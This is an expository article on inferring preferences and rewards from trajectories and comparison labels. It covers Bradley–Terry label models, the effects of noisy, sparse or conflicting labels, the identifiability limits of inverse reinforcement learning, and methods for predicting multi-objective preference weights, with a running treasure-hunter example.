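# Inferring unknown preferences from unlabelled trajectories, and what noisy or sparse preference labels do to learned behaviour

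## What is the preference behind a trajectory, and how can its label be missing or wrong?

Preference inference uses a record of someone's behaviour to work out what they wanted. The record may be a driver's route through a city, an investor's trades or a simulated robot's movements, and it rarely includes a statement of the goal. A driver who takes the longer road may dislike hills, traffic or motorways, but the position log contains only the road. Machine learning researchers try to recover the missing preference so that they can train a system to pursue the same goal in new situations. Economists study an older form of the problem, called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic,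 distance, hills, safety and scenery against one another. Recommendations based on the estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Researchers can also collect preference labels directly by asking an annotator which of two pieces of behaviour is better. These labels take human time, so there are usually few of them, and some are wrong.

### Trajectories, rewards and weights

A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and the speed of its joints, and an action is what the robot does next. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The demonstrator is the person or agent whose behaviour the trajectory records. The demonstrator's actions come from a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every state. One policy can produce many trajectories, because both the choice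 of action and the environment's response can involve chance.

A reward is a number that measures how good a single step was. In Rawat and Rust's chess example, a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Reinforcement learning methods search by trial and error for a policy with the highest total reward, often giving later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones. Few tasks have a scoring rule as clear as that of chess. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noted, for example, that it is unclear how to write a suitable reward, in terms of sensor measurements, for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg.

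People also tend to want several things at once. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir whose operators want electricity, water for irrigation and a low risk of floods. In such a problem, each step earns a list of numbers, one for each objective. The sum of these lists along a trajectory is the return vector, which has a separate total for each objective.

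A small example will serve throughout. A treasure hunter has two objectives, to collect treasure and to take few steps, and each step counts as −1. Three routes are open:

| Route | Treasure collected | Minus steps taken | Return vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | −1 | (2, −1) |
| Middle | 8 | −5 | (8, −5) |
| Long | 12 | −13 | (12, −13) |

The return vectors alone do not rank the routes, because the long route is best for treasure and the short one is best for steps. Hayes and colleagues note that, in general, vectors give only a partial ordering. We can discard a policy that is worse than another on every objective, but choosing among the rest requires information about which objective matters more.

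Preference weights supply that information. They are numbers, usually summing to 1, that say how much one unit of each objective counts for someone. Multiplying each entry of the return vector by its weight and adding up the results turns the vector into a single score. If the hunter puts weight w on treasure and 1 − w on steps, the middle route scores

8w − 5(1 − w) = 13w − 5.

The same route scores −2.4 with a weight of 0.2 on treasure, 1.5 with a weight of 0.5, and 5.4 with a weight of 0.8. The weights also depend on the units. If the hunter counted treasure in half-units, every treasure figure would double, and the same preference would need different weights. The next section covers how much the choice of a route reveals about the weights.

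A weighted sum cannot express every preference. Suppose the hunter owes 10 units of treasure and has no use for less than that or for any extra. The value of treasure then jumps at 10 and is flat elsewhere, which no fixed weight can reproduce. Hayes and colleagues warn that many real preferences are non-linear in this way. Most work on preference inference still uses weights, because they reduce an unknown preference to a short list of numbers.

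### Two meanings of "preference"

The literature uses "preference" in two senses, which Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) distinguish in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They use it to mean a weight vector over known objectives, while much other work uses it to mean a ranking of behaviour.

A dataset can label each trajectory with its demonstrator's preference weights, such as (0.8, 0.2). People find these weights hard to specify. Lu and colleagues describe a portfolio manager who cares more about profit than risk but doesn't know whether the weight on profit should be 0.7 or 0.8. They add that a small error in the stated weights can lead to a significantly different policy.

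A comparison label records which of two trajectories or segments the annotator prefers, without requiring a numerical score. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds to answer the average query. They could choose one clip, call the two equally good or say that they could not compare them. A tie was recorded as half a vote for each clip, and incomparable pairs were left out of the database. Comparisons are easy to make, but each one carries very little information, at most a single yes or no.

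The two kinds of label can appear together. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) store each comparison with the weight vector under which the annotator made it, because the correct label for a pair can change with the weights. For example, a hunter who hates walking and a hunter who loves gold will disagree about whether the short or the long route is better, and each will be right given their own preferences.

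*From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) considers a reward that can take only a few distinct values, all of them unknown. We can still count how often each value occurs along a trajectory, and the total reward is the sum of each count times its value. The counts therefore act as a multiobjective return vector, and the unknown values act as its weights. Comparisons between trajectories narrow down what those values can be.

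### From total reward to a comparison label

To learn from comparisons, a method needs some assumption about how an annotator's preference produces a label. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) and R(B) for the total reward of segments A and B. The probability that the annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

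The right-hand side is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 for segment A gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Mu and colleagues use the weighted sum of the objectives as the total when the annotator judges under known preference weights. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (January 2026) still presents the formula as part of the standard framework.

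Only the difference between the segments' total rewards matters. When the segments have equal length, adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change that difference, so labels cannot determine the overall level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation.

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores behaviour. Training adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. For a pair with a predicted lead of 3, the penalty is about 0.05 if the label agrees with the prediction and about 3.05 if it is reversed, some sixty times as much. A single wrong label on an obvious pair can therefore change the model more than dozens of correct labels.

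The formula assumes that annotators waver over close pairs and almost never make mistakes on lopsided ones. Christiano and colleagues thought human raters would make some mistakes however large the difference, so they assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the predicted probability of the less likely answer never falls below 5 per cent. This is still a crude model of a person. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, uses the Bradley–Terry model without assuming any knowledge of how an annotator is irrational or biased, and notes that this could lead to poor inference.

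### Three ways to learn from trajectories

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what a demonstrator did. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the data as usually pairs of states and actions, though sometimes only the states are available. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats the recorded action as the correct answer for the recorded state, such as turning right at a particular fork, and uses no preference label. It relies on the demonstrator's behaviour being worth copying, because the policy learns the demonstrator's mistakes too. Preference information can enter when someone selects the trajectories, or when each trajectory is labelled with its demonstrator's preference weights and the policy takes those weights as an input, which makes it a preference-conditioned policy. Without the weights, a dataset that mixes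 hunters who take the short route with hunters who take the long one contains conflicting actions at the same fork and nothing to explain the conflict.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that would explain the behaviour, so that a new policy can pursue the same reward elsewhere. Rawat and Rust illustrate the advantage with the Danish car market. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data contain almost no evidence of what buyers would do under a lower tax. Economists estimated buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict behaviour at other rates, which they could not have done by copying past purchases. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, only the weights need to be inferred. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, a paper of May 2026, gives the usual condition that the best policy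 for the inferred weights should accumulate, on average, as much of each feature as the demonstrator did. For the treasure hunter, the features are treasure and steps, and the inferred weights represent the preference between them. No annotator is needed because the method replaces labels with the assumption that the demonstrator chose well, perhaps with some randomness. Weng objects that people are known not to act optimally. Even a perfect demonstrator's behaviour does not identify a single reward, since a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good and so fits any record.

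Preference-based reinforcement learning starts from comparison labels. It suits tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a non-human shape. In Christiano and colleagues' system, three processes run in parallel: a policy acts in the environment and learns from the rewards that the current reward model predicts, the system sends pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories to a human, and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. Labels, including wrong ones, affect the policy only through the reward model. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes an offline version, in which the segments come from a fixed dataset and the learner never acts in the environment during training.

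### Five conditions of the labels

A comparison label is wrong when it contradicts the annotator's own preference. Researchers can count these errors exactly when they use a simulated teacher, a program that labels trajectories from a known reward and makes mistakes on purpose. With human annotators, they can only estimate the count because they don't know the correct labels.

Labels may be absent. Lu and colleagues' method, for example, uses demonstrations without any questions to the user. The trajectories may also lack a shared purpose. Shin and colleagues allow for datasets in which some trajectories come from random movement and others from various policies or tasks, so no single preference is behind all of them.

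Mu and colleagues point out that when labels are few, a reward model can overfit, matching the labels it has seen but misjudging other pairs. In the treasure map example, suppose an annotator prefers the long route to the middle one and the middle one to the short one. A preference for treasure would explain both labels, but so would a preference for walking, because the longer routes also have more treasure. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a label for a pair that separates them, such as two routes with equal treasure but different lengths.

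Some labels may be wrong at random, regardless of what the segments contain. The flip rate is the share of comparison labels that are reversed. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random, which corresponds to a flip rate of 5 per cent. If the flip rate is below one half and the errors are independent, repeated labels of the same pair will tend towards the right answer.

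Repeated labelling does not help when labels are systematically wrong. Researchers call this feature-dependent noise when the chance of an error depends on the content of the segments. For example, an annotator who watches short clips of the hunter may notice every piece of treasure but lose track of the steps. The labels will then reflect treasure alone, and more of them will only fit the reward model more closely to a preference the annotator does not hold. Experiments with human annotators are needed to find out which mistakes people make and how often.

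Finally, labels may come from people who disagree. Around the reservoir that Hayes and colleagues describe, farmers downstream want a full lake before the irrigation season, and residents on the shore want room for flood water. Each group can label every pair correctly by its own standard. Suppose 60 annotators prefer one plan and 40 prefer the other, all without hesitation. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled labels would find a small difference in total reward, about 0.4. It would find the same difference for a hundred people who share one weak preference and often waver. The two situations can't be distinguished unless the dataset also records who gave each label. With three or more groups, the majority preferences can form a cycle, with plan A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of total rewards can reproduce this cycle, because A's total would have to be both higher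 and lower than C's. Weng describes such cycles for comparisons between policies and connects them with voting theory.

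## When can behaviour reveal the preference that produced it?

A trajectory usually fits a whole range of preferences. The treasure hunter's three routes earn the return vectors (2, −1), (8, −5) and (12, −13). With weight w on treasure and 1 − w on steps, they score

- short route: 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1
- middle route: 13w − 5, as before
- long route: 12w − 13(1 − w) = 25w − 13

The middle route beats the short one when 13w − 5 > 3w − 1, which means w > 0.4. It beats the long one when 13w − 5 > 25w − 13, which means w < 2/3. If the hunter always picks the best route and we see them take the middle one, we learn only that w lies between 0.4 and 2/3, no matter how many times we watch the same trip.

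The short route is best for preference weights below 0.4, and the long route is best for weights above 0.67. These two ranges and the one between them are each a policy region, a set of preference weights for which the same policy is optimal.

### Errors in weights and errors in behaviour

The size of the error in an estimated weight is a poor predictor of whether the resulting behaviour is right. Suppose the hunter's true weight is 0.41, for which the middle route is correct. An estimate of 0.39 is off by only 0.02, but a system that acts on it takes the short route. With an estimate of 0.65, which is off by 0.24, the system still takes the middle route.

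To deal with this, Lu and colleagues count an inferred weight as correct if it falls in the same policy region as the true one. When they don't know the regions, they calculate the squared difference between the return vectors that the inferred and true weights produce. This is (8 − 2)² + (−5 + 1)² = 52 for the estimate of 0.39 and zero for the estimate of 0.65.

The squared difference can make a mistake look worse than it is. At the true weight of 0.41, the middle route scores 0.33 and the short one 0.23, so wrongly choosing the short route lowers the score by only 0.10. Near a boundary, the routes on either side are almost equally good, so a small error in the weights does little harm if the preference really is a weighted sum. But if the hunter owes someone 5 units of treasure, the short route is much worse than its score suggests, and the gap between the return vectors better indicates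 how serious the mistake is.

Corner weights are the weights at which the best policy changes. If we plot each route's score as a line against w, the best score follows whichever line is highest. It bends at w = 0.4, where the short and middle routes both score 0.2, and again at w = 2/3, where the middle and long routes both score about 3.67. The formal definition uses every pair of a weight vector and a number at least as high as every policy's score under those weights. These pairs form a region, and the corner weights are the weights at its corners, which here include the ends of the range, w = 0 and w = 1. With three objectives, the possible weights fill a triangle, and the regions where each policy is best are polygons inside it.

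Lu and colleagues call two policies equivalent if their demonstrations are identical under a chosen measure, such as the difference in return vectors. Hunters with weights of 0.45 and 0.65 have equivalent policies on this map. For demonstrators who make mistakes, the definition allows a difference of up to a threshold δ, which must be small enough that an error-prone version of one policy isn't counted as equivalent to a policy from another region.

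The width of a region also affects how hard it is to infer weights that fall inside it. In Deep Sea Treasure, a grid world in which an agent weighs ten treasures against travel time, Lu and colleagues found that two older inference methods did well on the treasures with the largest regions and worse on those with narrow regions in the middle of the range. The study's accuracy score averages over a fine grid of weights, so wide regions count for more.

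### What imperfect choices add

A hunter who sometimes takes the second-best route gives away more than one who never does. Suppose the probability of each route is proportional to exp(score), the same form as in the Bradley–Terry model. The logarithm of how many times more often the hunter takes the middle route than the short one is then

(13w − 5) − (3w − 1) = 10w − 4.

If the hunter takes the middle route 2.7 times as often, the logarithm is about 1 and w must be about 0.5. With enough trips to measure the frequencies, we can narrow the range for w to a single value. The calculation depends on our assumption that we know how the hunter's choices vary.

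Many theorems make a similar assumption about every action. They describe an entropy-regularised agent, which maximises its total reward plus a bonus for varying its choices. A constant λ sets the size of the bonus. The agent takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

So far the objectives were known and only their weights were missing. If the objectives are unknown too, the reward could be any function of states and actions, and many more explanations fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. It covers an agent that always acts optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. A policy π is optimal for the reward R exactly when, for every action a,

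(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, P_π is the same table when the agent follows π, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the action π chooses leads to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action would reach.

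These inequalities are linear in R, so the rewards that satisfy them form a flat-sided region, a many-dimensional version of the hunter's range from 0.4 to 0.67. Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies them all.

Amin and Singh distinguish differences in reward that never affect optimal behaviour from those that affect it only in some environments. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent. Other pairs of rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x, and one such path passes through a square y. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like y a little. Its behaviour in a second maze can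 show that y is rewarding, and its behaviour in a third can show that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

Potential-based shaping is a further source of ambiguity. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for states where the task ends, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the middle route passes through a camp, and we set Φ to 3 at the camp and 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, the hunter gains 3 on arriving at the camp and loses 3 on leaving it, so the total for the route stays the same. The gain and loss still cancel with discounting, because the factor γ makes up for the one-step delay. In general, the total for every complete trajectory from a given start changes by the same amount, −Φ(start), so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this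 holds in every environment. The original and shaped rewards value the camp very differently, but we can't tell which one the hunter has from optimal behaviour, however much of it we observe.

Comparison labels have similar limits. An annotator who always gives the same answer to the same comparison reveals only the order of the trajectories, but if the answers vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, they also reveal the differences between the trajectories' returns. Shaping adds the same amount to all complete trajectories from one starting point, so comparisons between them cannot detect it. Comparisons of short clips sometimes can, because a clip that ends at the camp scores 3 more under the shaped reward. Its label may therefore rule that reward out, provided the annotator judges the clip by the reward inside it and not by where the hunter is heading.

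Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If all the rewards that would have produced the same data lead to the same result in the intended use, it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. For example, the learner doesn't see per-step rewards when each label covers a whole trajectory. But Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that comparisons of whole trajectories can be enough to learn a near-optimal policy from a fixed dataset, if the data cover what the best policy would do and the learner's models are flexible enough.

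The hunter's range of weights passes the test on the original map, where every weight between 0.4 and 0.67 selects the middle route. Suppose someone builds a bridge that cuts the long route from 13 steps to 9. The long route's score becomes 12w − 9(1 − w) = 21w − 9, which exceeds the middle route's score when w is above 0.5. Weights in the old range above 0.5 now select the long route, while those below 0.5 still select the middle one, so the range fails the test on the new map.

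### Several environments, discount rates or experts

We can also learn more about w by watching which route the hunter takes after the bridge opens. w must lie between 0.5 and 0.67 if the hunter switches to the long route, and between 0.4 and 0.5 if the hunter stays on the middle route. Several theorems describe how much we can learn this way.

Amin and Singh consider an observer who can design environments freely and knows the agent's full policy in each one. They assume that the agent is optimal and that its reward depends only on the state. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent stay where it is or move to the partner state. Its choice shows which of the two is better, so each round eliminates half the candidates for the best state. A similar elimination finds the worst state. At each remaining state, the observer then lets the agent choose between staying there and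 taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent places that state on a scale from worst to best.

Each round can cover all states at once, so the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), for d states and a permitted error of ε. About twenty environments would therefore be enough to estimate the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01. This determines the reward up to scale and an added constant, unless the true reward is constant. Amin and Singh acknowledge that no real observer can rewire a driver's city like this. They also study an observer who can choose only from a fixed set of environments, and prove that picking the most informative one each time comes close to the best possible plan.

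An observer who can't design environments may still find two that differ. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work with entropy-regularised agents whose reward may depend on both the state and the action. They first show what a single environment leaves open. If such an agent follows the policy π, its reward must have the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

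where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, the sum runs over all next states, and v(s) is the value of state s. Any choice of v gives a reward that explains the policy perfectly. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers and the policy supplies 300 independent ones, which leaves 100 free. Behaviour shows how good an action is overall, but not how much of that comes at once and how much later.

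Observing a second agent with the same reward, but a different discount rate or environment, gives a second set of equations. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant if the two problems are "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

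This condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent one that a computer can test. The test places the matrices I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side for each action a, where 1 and 2 denote the two environments, and stacks the results. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations that the two policies supply for 2|S| unknown values, one per state in each environment. It is always less than 2|S| because the policies cannot determine the added constant.

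If the experts differ only in discount rate, the condition for recovering the reward is that the differences between the actions' transition tables have rank |S| − 1, which requires the actions to have sufficiently varied effects. Under the same condition, a single expert in a single environment can reveal a reward that depends only on the state. In a 100-square grid world, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant from two simulated experts, whether the experts differed only in discount rate or only in how often their moves went astray.

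No number of experts can fully reveal the reward when part of the state changes on its own, like the weather. If the hunter enjoys sunshine, no choice of route will show it, because no route brings the sun out. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable whose changes depend only on its own past. Their example is a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts at random. Identifying the reward from two experts required a matrix of rank 799, but the rank was only 552. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and new investment), the two experts' behaviour determined the weights exactly. This is a strong argument for using known objectives where they exist. They also give a weaker rank condition under which every reward that fits the observed experts leads to the best policy in a particular new environment.

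These theorems require the experts to share the same reward, so ten drivers with different preferences do not count as ten experts, although one driver whose city changes over time can stand in for several. They also assume exact knowledge of each policy, but policies estimated from real data are only approximate. If two environments barely differ, they may meet the rank condition, yet small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also describes most existing work as using data from a single fixed environment, which leaves no second environment for the theorems to use.

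### Preferences and planning errors

All these theorems assume that we know how the demonstrator turns a preference into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is whatever process, rational or not, turns the reward into a policy. The observer sees only the combination. Each of these hunters takes the middle route:

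| What the hunter wants | How the hunter plans |
|---|---|
| Treasure and few steps, weighted equally | Picks the route with the highest score |
| The exact opposite | Picks the route with the lowest score |
| Nothing at all | Takes the middle route out of habit |
| To walk the middle route for its own sake | Picks the route with the highest score |

For any reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Observing more environments doesn't help distinguish the two hunters, because they make the same choices on every map. An assistant that mistook the second hunter for the first would, in trying to help, do what the second hunter least wants.

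Choosing the simplest explanation cannot distinguish a preference from its opposite, and it tends to favour explanations that treat either every action as intended or none. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The last two hunters in the table add only a few lines to that program, to say "do this" or "want to do this". Reversing both the reward and the planner of any pair adds only two minus signs.

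A believable account of a person is probably longer than a degenerate one, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are short, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the sensible ones are longer.

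People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, which suggests that they share assumptions they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer preferences. They point to an early method that starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic biases. The hunter example shows how an assumption can help, since assuming that choices followed exp(score) narrowed a range of weights to a single number.

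How weak an assumption about people's planning can be depends on the mistakes they make. Suppose a hunter with a weight of 0.5 always believes that the long route takes 7 steps when it really takes 13. They expect it to score 2.5, against 1.5 for the middle route, so they always take it. An observer who assumes good planning will infer a weight above 0.67, and seeing more trips will only make the observer more confident in this wrong estimate. Asking the hunter to compare routes avoids the problem only if the same false belief doesn't affect their answers. Answers are also behaviour, so inferring a preference from them requires its own assumptions.

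Some methods return a range of explanations. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) infer a probability distribution over rewards from expert demonstrations in *Q-Based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with tests on tasks including a driving simulation and two Atari games. If we start by considering every weight equally likely and then see an error-free hunter take the middle route, we should rule out weights outside the range 0.4 to 0.67 and consider those inside it equally likely. The distribution shows how uncertain the preference remains after we see the behaviour, given a model of how the demonstrator chooses. If that model is wrong, the true preference may lie outside the range, as it does for the hunter who misjudges the long route.

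## How are preference weights predicted when the objectives are known?

If the objectives are known, only a short list of weights has to be inferred. The obvious method is to guess some weights, train an agent to pursue them and check whether it behaves like the demonstrator, but the training takes most of the computation. Newer methods either train one agent that can follow any weights, so that each new demonstrator requires little extra computation, or work from recorded data without a simulator.

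### Guessing weights and retraining

Akiko Ikenaga and Sachiyo Arai published the projection method in 2018. In the version Lu and colleagues reimplemented, the search starts from a random weight vector and trains an agent from scratch to maximise the reward under those weights. It then compares the agent's return vector with the demonstrator's. If the two differ, it repeats the process with another weight vector and a new agent.

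Suppose the treasure hunter takes the middle route, which earns (8, −5). An agent trained with a guessed weight of 0.2 on treasure takes the short route and earns (2, −1), so the guess is wrong. Any guess between 0.4 and 0.67 reproduces the hunter's return. That range covers a little over a quarter of the possible weights, so guessing at random would mean training about four agents on average to find a match. With five or six objectives, the matching share can be much smaller.

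Naoya Takayama and Arai replaced random guesses with directed ones in 2022. Their method, multiplicative-weights apprenticeship learning (MWAL), uses the difference between the two returns to decide which weights to raise. After each round of training, it changes every weight by the rule

w_n ← w_n × (1 + √(2 log k / N))^(−(μ_n − μ_En)).

Here k is the number of objectives, N is the total number of rounds, μ_n is the agent's average total on objective n, and μ_En is the demonstrator's. If the agent collects more of an objective than the demonstrator did, the exponent is negative and the weight falls.

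With two objectives, 100 rounds and natural logarithms, the bracket is 1 + √(2 × 0.693 / 100), or about 1.118. If both weights start at 0.5, and the agent averages (0.8, 0.3) while the demonstrator averages (0.5, 0.6), the first weight becomes 0.5 × 1.118^(−0.3) ≈ 0.4836 and the second becomes 0.5 × 1.118^(0.3) ≈ 0.5170. Dividing both by their sum gives about (0.483, 0.517). This correction is in the right direction but small, and the next one requires training another agent.

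Larger returns produce larger corrections. If the search for the hunter's weights starts with a treasure weight of 0.8, the agent takes the long route and earns (12, −13), which is 4 more treasure and 8 more steps than the hunter's trip. One update with the same bracket lowers that weight to 0.51, well inside the right range.

The rule works less well when the demonstrator makes mistakes. Suppose the hunter takes the middle route but wanders for three extra steps, earning (8, −8). No weight can reproduce this return, because an agent that has learned the map never wanders. The weight on treasure starts at 0.5, and the agent takes the middle route in fewer steps than the hunter. Each update therefore lowers the weight on steps and raises the weight on treasure, first to 0.58, then 0.66, then 0.73. At 0.73 the agent switches to the long route, and the next update returns the weight to exactly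 0.5. The search repeats this loop until the rounds run out, so the answer depends on where it stops.

Lu and colleagues found that MWAL had this problem when they gave it imperfect demonstrations. The projection method did somewhat better, because a random search can still find weights close to the right ones by chance.

### One agent for every weight

Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan's convex hull value iteration, from 2008, learns the best policies for all weights at once. It is mainly a method for solving tasks with several objectives, but the learned values can also be used to infer preferences. Each action a demonstrator chooses implies an inequality, that no alternative was better under the demonstrator's weights. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities are the possible preferences.

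For a hunter who takes the middle route, the inequalities give the policy region found earlier, from 0.4 to 0.67, without any search. But if the hunter also takes the short route once by mistake, that trip adds the inequality w < 0.4, and no weight fits both trips. In their comparison of methods, Lu and colleagues therefore list this one as unable to handle suboptimal demonstrations.

Envelope Q-learning, which Runzhe Yang, Xingyuan Sun and Karthik Narasimhan published in 2019, also trains one agent for all preferences. To find a hidden preference, it keeps the learned policies fixed and searches for the input weights that score highest under that preference. This requires a score for what the agent does, such as a rating from the hunter after each trip, and a recorded trajectory doesn't contain one.

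Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, infer weights from the probabilities that a trained policy assigns to the demonstrator's actions. They use a simulated robot that searches a house for an object. At midnight, with a child asleep, its owner may want it to avoid bumping into things, while someone in a hurry only wants the object quickly. For time, exploration and safety, they suggest weights of (0, 0.3, 0.7) in the quiet search and (1, 0, 0) in the urgent one.

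The policy receives a weight vector as an input along with the camera image. During training, each episode uses a new random vector, so the policy learns to behave differently under different weights. Hwang and colleagues trained it for 130 million steps in 10,000 simulated houses and then froze it. Given one human demonstration, they look for the weights w that minimise

−Σ log π(a_t | s_t; w),

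where a_t is the action the person took in state s_t at step t. In other words, they choose the weights under which the policy would have been most likely to do what the person did. They adjust the weights by gradient descent from several starting points and average the results. There are at most five numbers to fit, so this is far cheaper than training an agent.

Weights can only be inferred if they visibly change the policy's behaviour. When Hwang and colleagues gave house exploration four times the weight of each other objective, the normalised exploration score rose from 0.34 to 1.00. Giving safety the same extra weight raised the safety score only from 0.77 to 0.83. People may also act differently from the policy for reasons unrelated to their preferences, such as clumsiness with the controls, and the fitted weights will partly reflect those differences.

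Hwang and colleagues tested the method on real users in five scenarios, each prioritising one or two of five objectives. Weights inferred from a single demonstration had a cosine similarity of 0.707 with weights chosen by human experts, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Equal weights on all five objectives, which contain no information about the user, would score 0.45 against a preference for one objective alone and 0.63 against an even split between two. One demonstration therefore seems to help only a little.

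When the same users compared pairs of trajectories, 50 comparisons gave a similarity of 0.358, which is below the lowest score equal weights can get, and 500 gave 0.897. Hwang and colleagues got better results by showing users two groups of trajectories, each generated under a single set of weights. A larger sample makes the difference in style easier to see, and each answer rules out part of the weight space. With two trajectories per group, 25 comparisons gave 0.935. ChatGPT reached 0.614 when asked to reason step by step and turn a written instruction into weights.

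In a separate test, participants read a scenario and chose between a trajectory generated for it and one generated for another scenario. They preferred the intended trajectory in 65 per cent of cases when its weights came from comparisons of groups of two, 60 per cent when they came from a written instruction and 55.6 per cent when they came from a single demonstration, which is barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Demonstrations also gave the most evenly spread weights of the three. Hwang and colleagues think this could be because several similar weight vectors can produce the same trajectory.

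### Learning to map trajectories to weights

The method that Lu and colleagues propose, dynamic weight-based preference inference, treats the problem as ordinary regression. A network learns to predict weights from trajectories, using examples that a simulated agent produces with known weights. No human data is needed for training. It has three stages:

1. Train an agent that can follow any weights. In a small environment, the agent keeps a separate table of action values for each weight vector. In a larger one, a single network takes the weights as an extra input.
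2. For each weight vector in a fine grid, let the agent generate trajectories, and store each with the weights behind it.
3. Train a second network to predict the weights from a trajectory's return vector, with the squared error as the penalty.

Inferring a new demonstrator's weights then takes a single pass through the second network.

Half of the training trajectories are deliberately suboptimal. In each state, the agent discards its lowest-valued actions and picks at random among the rest, so it makes plausible second-best choices and few absurd ones. The random choice is meant to favour better actions, but the published formula has a minus sign that would favour worse ones and needs correcting to reproduce the method. In their 2023 version, Lu and colleagues simulated mistakes by adding unnecessary time steps to three quarters of the training data.

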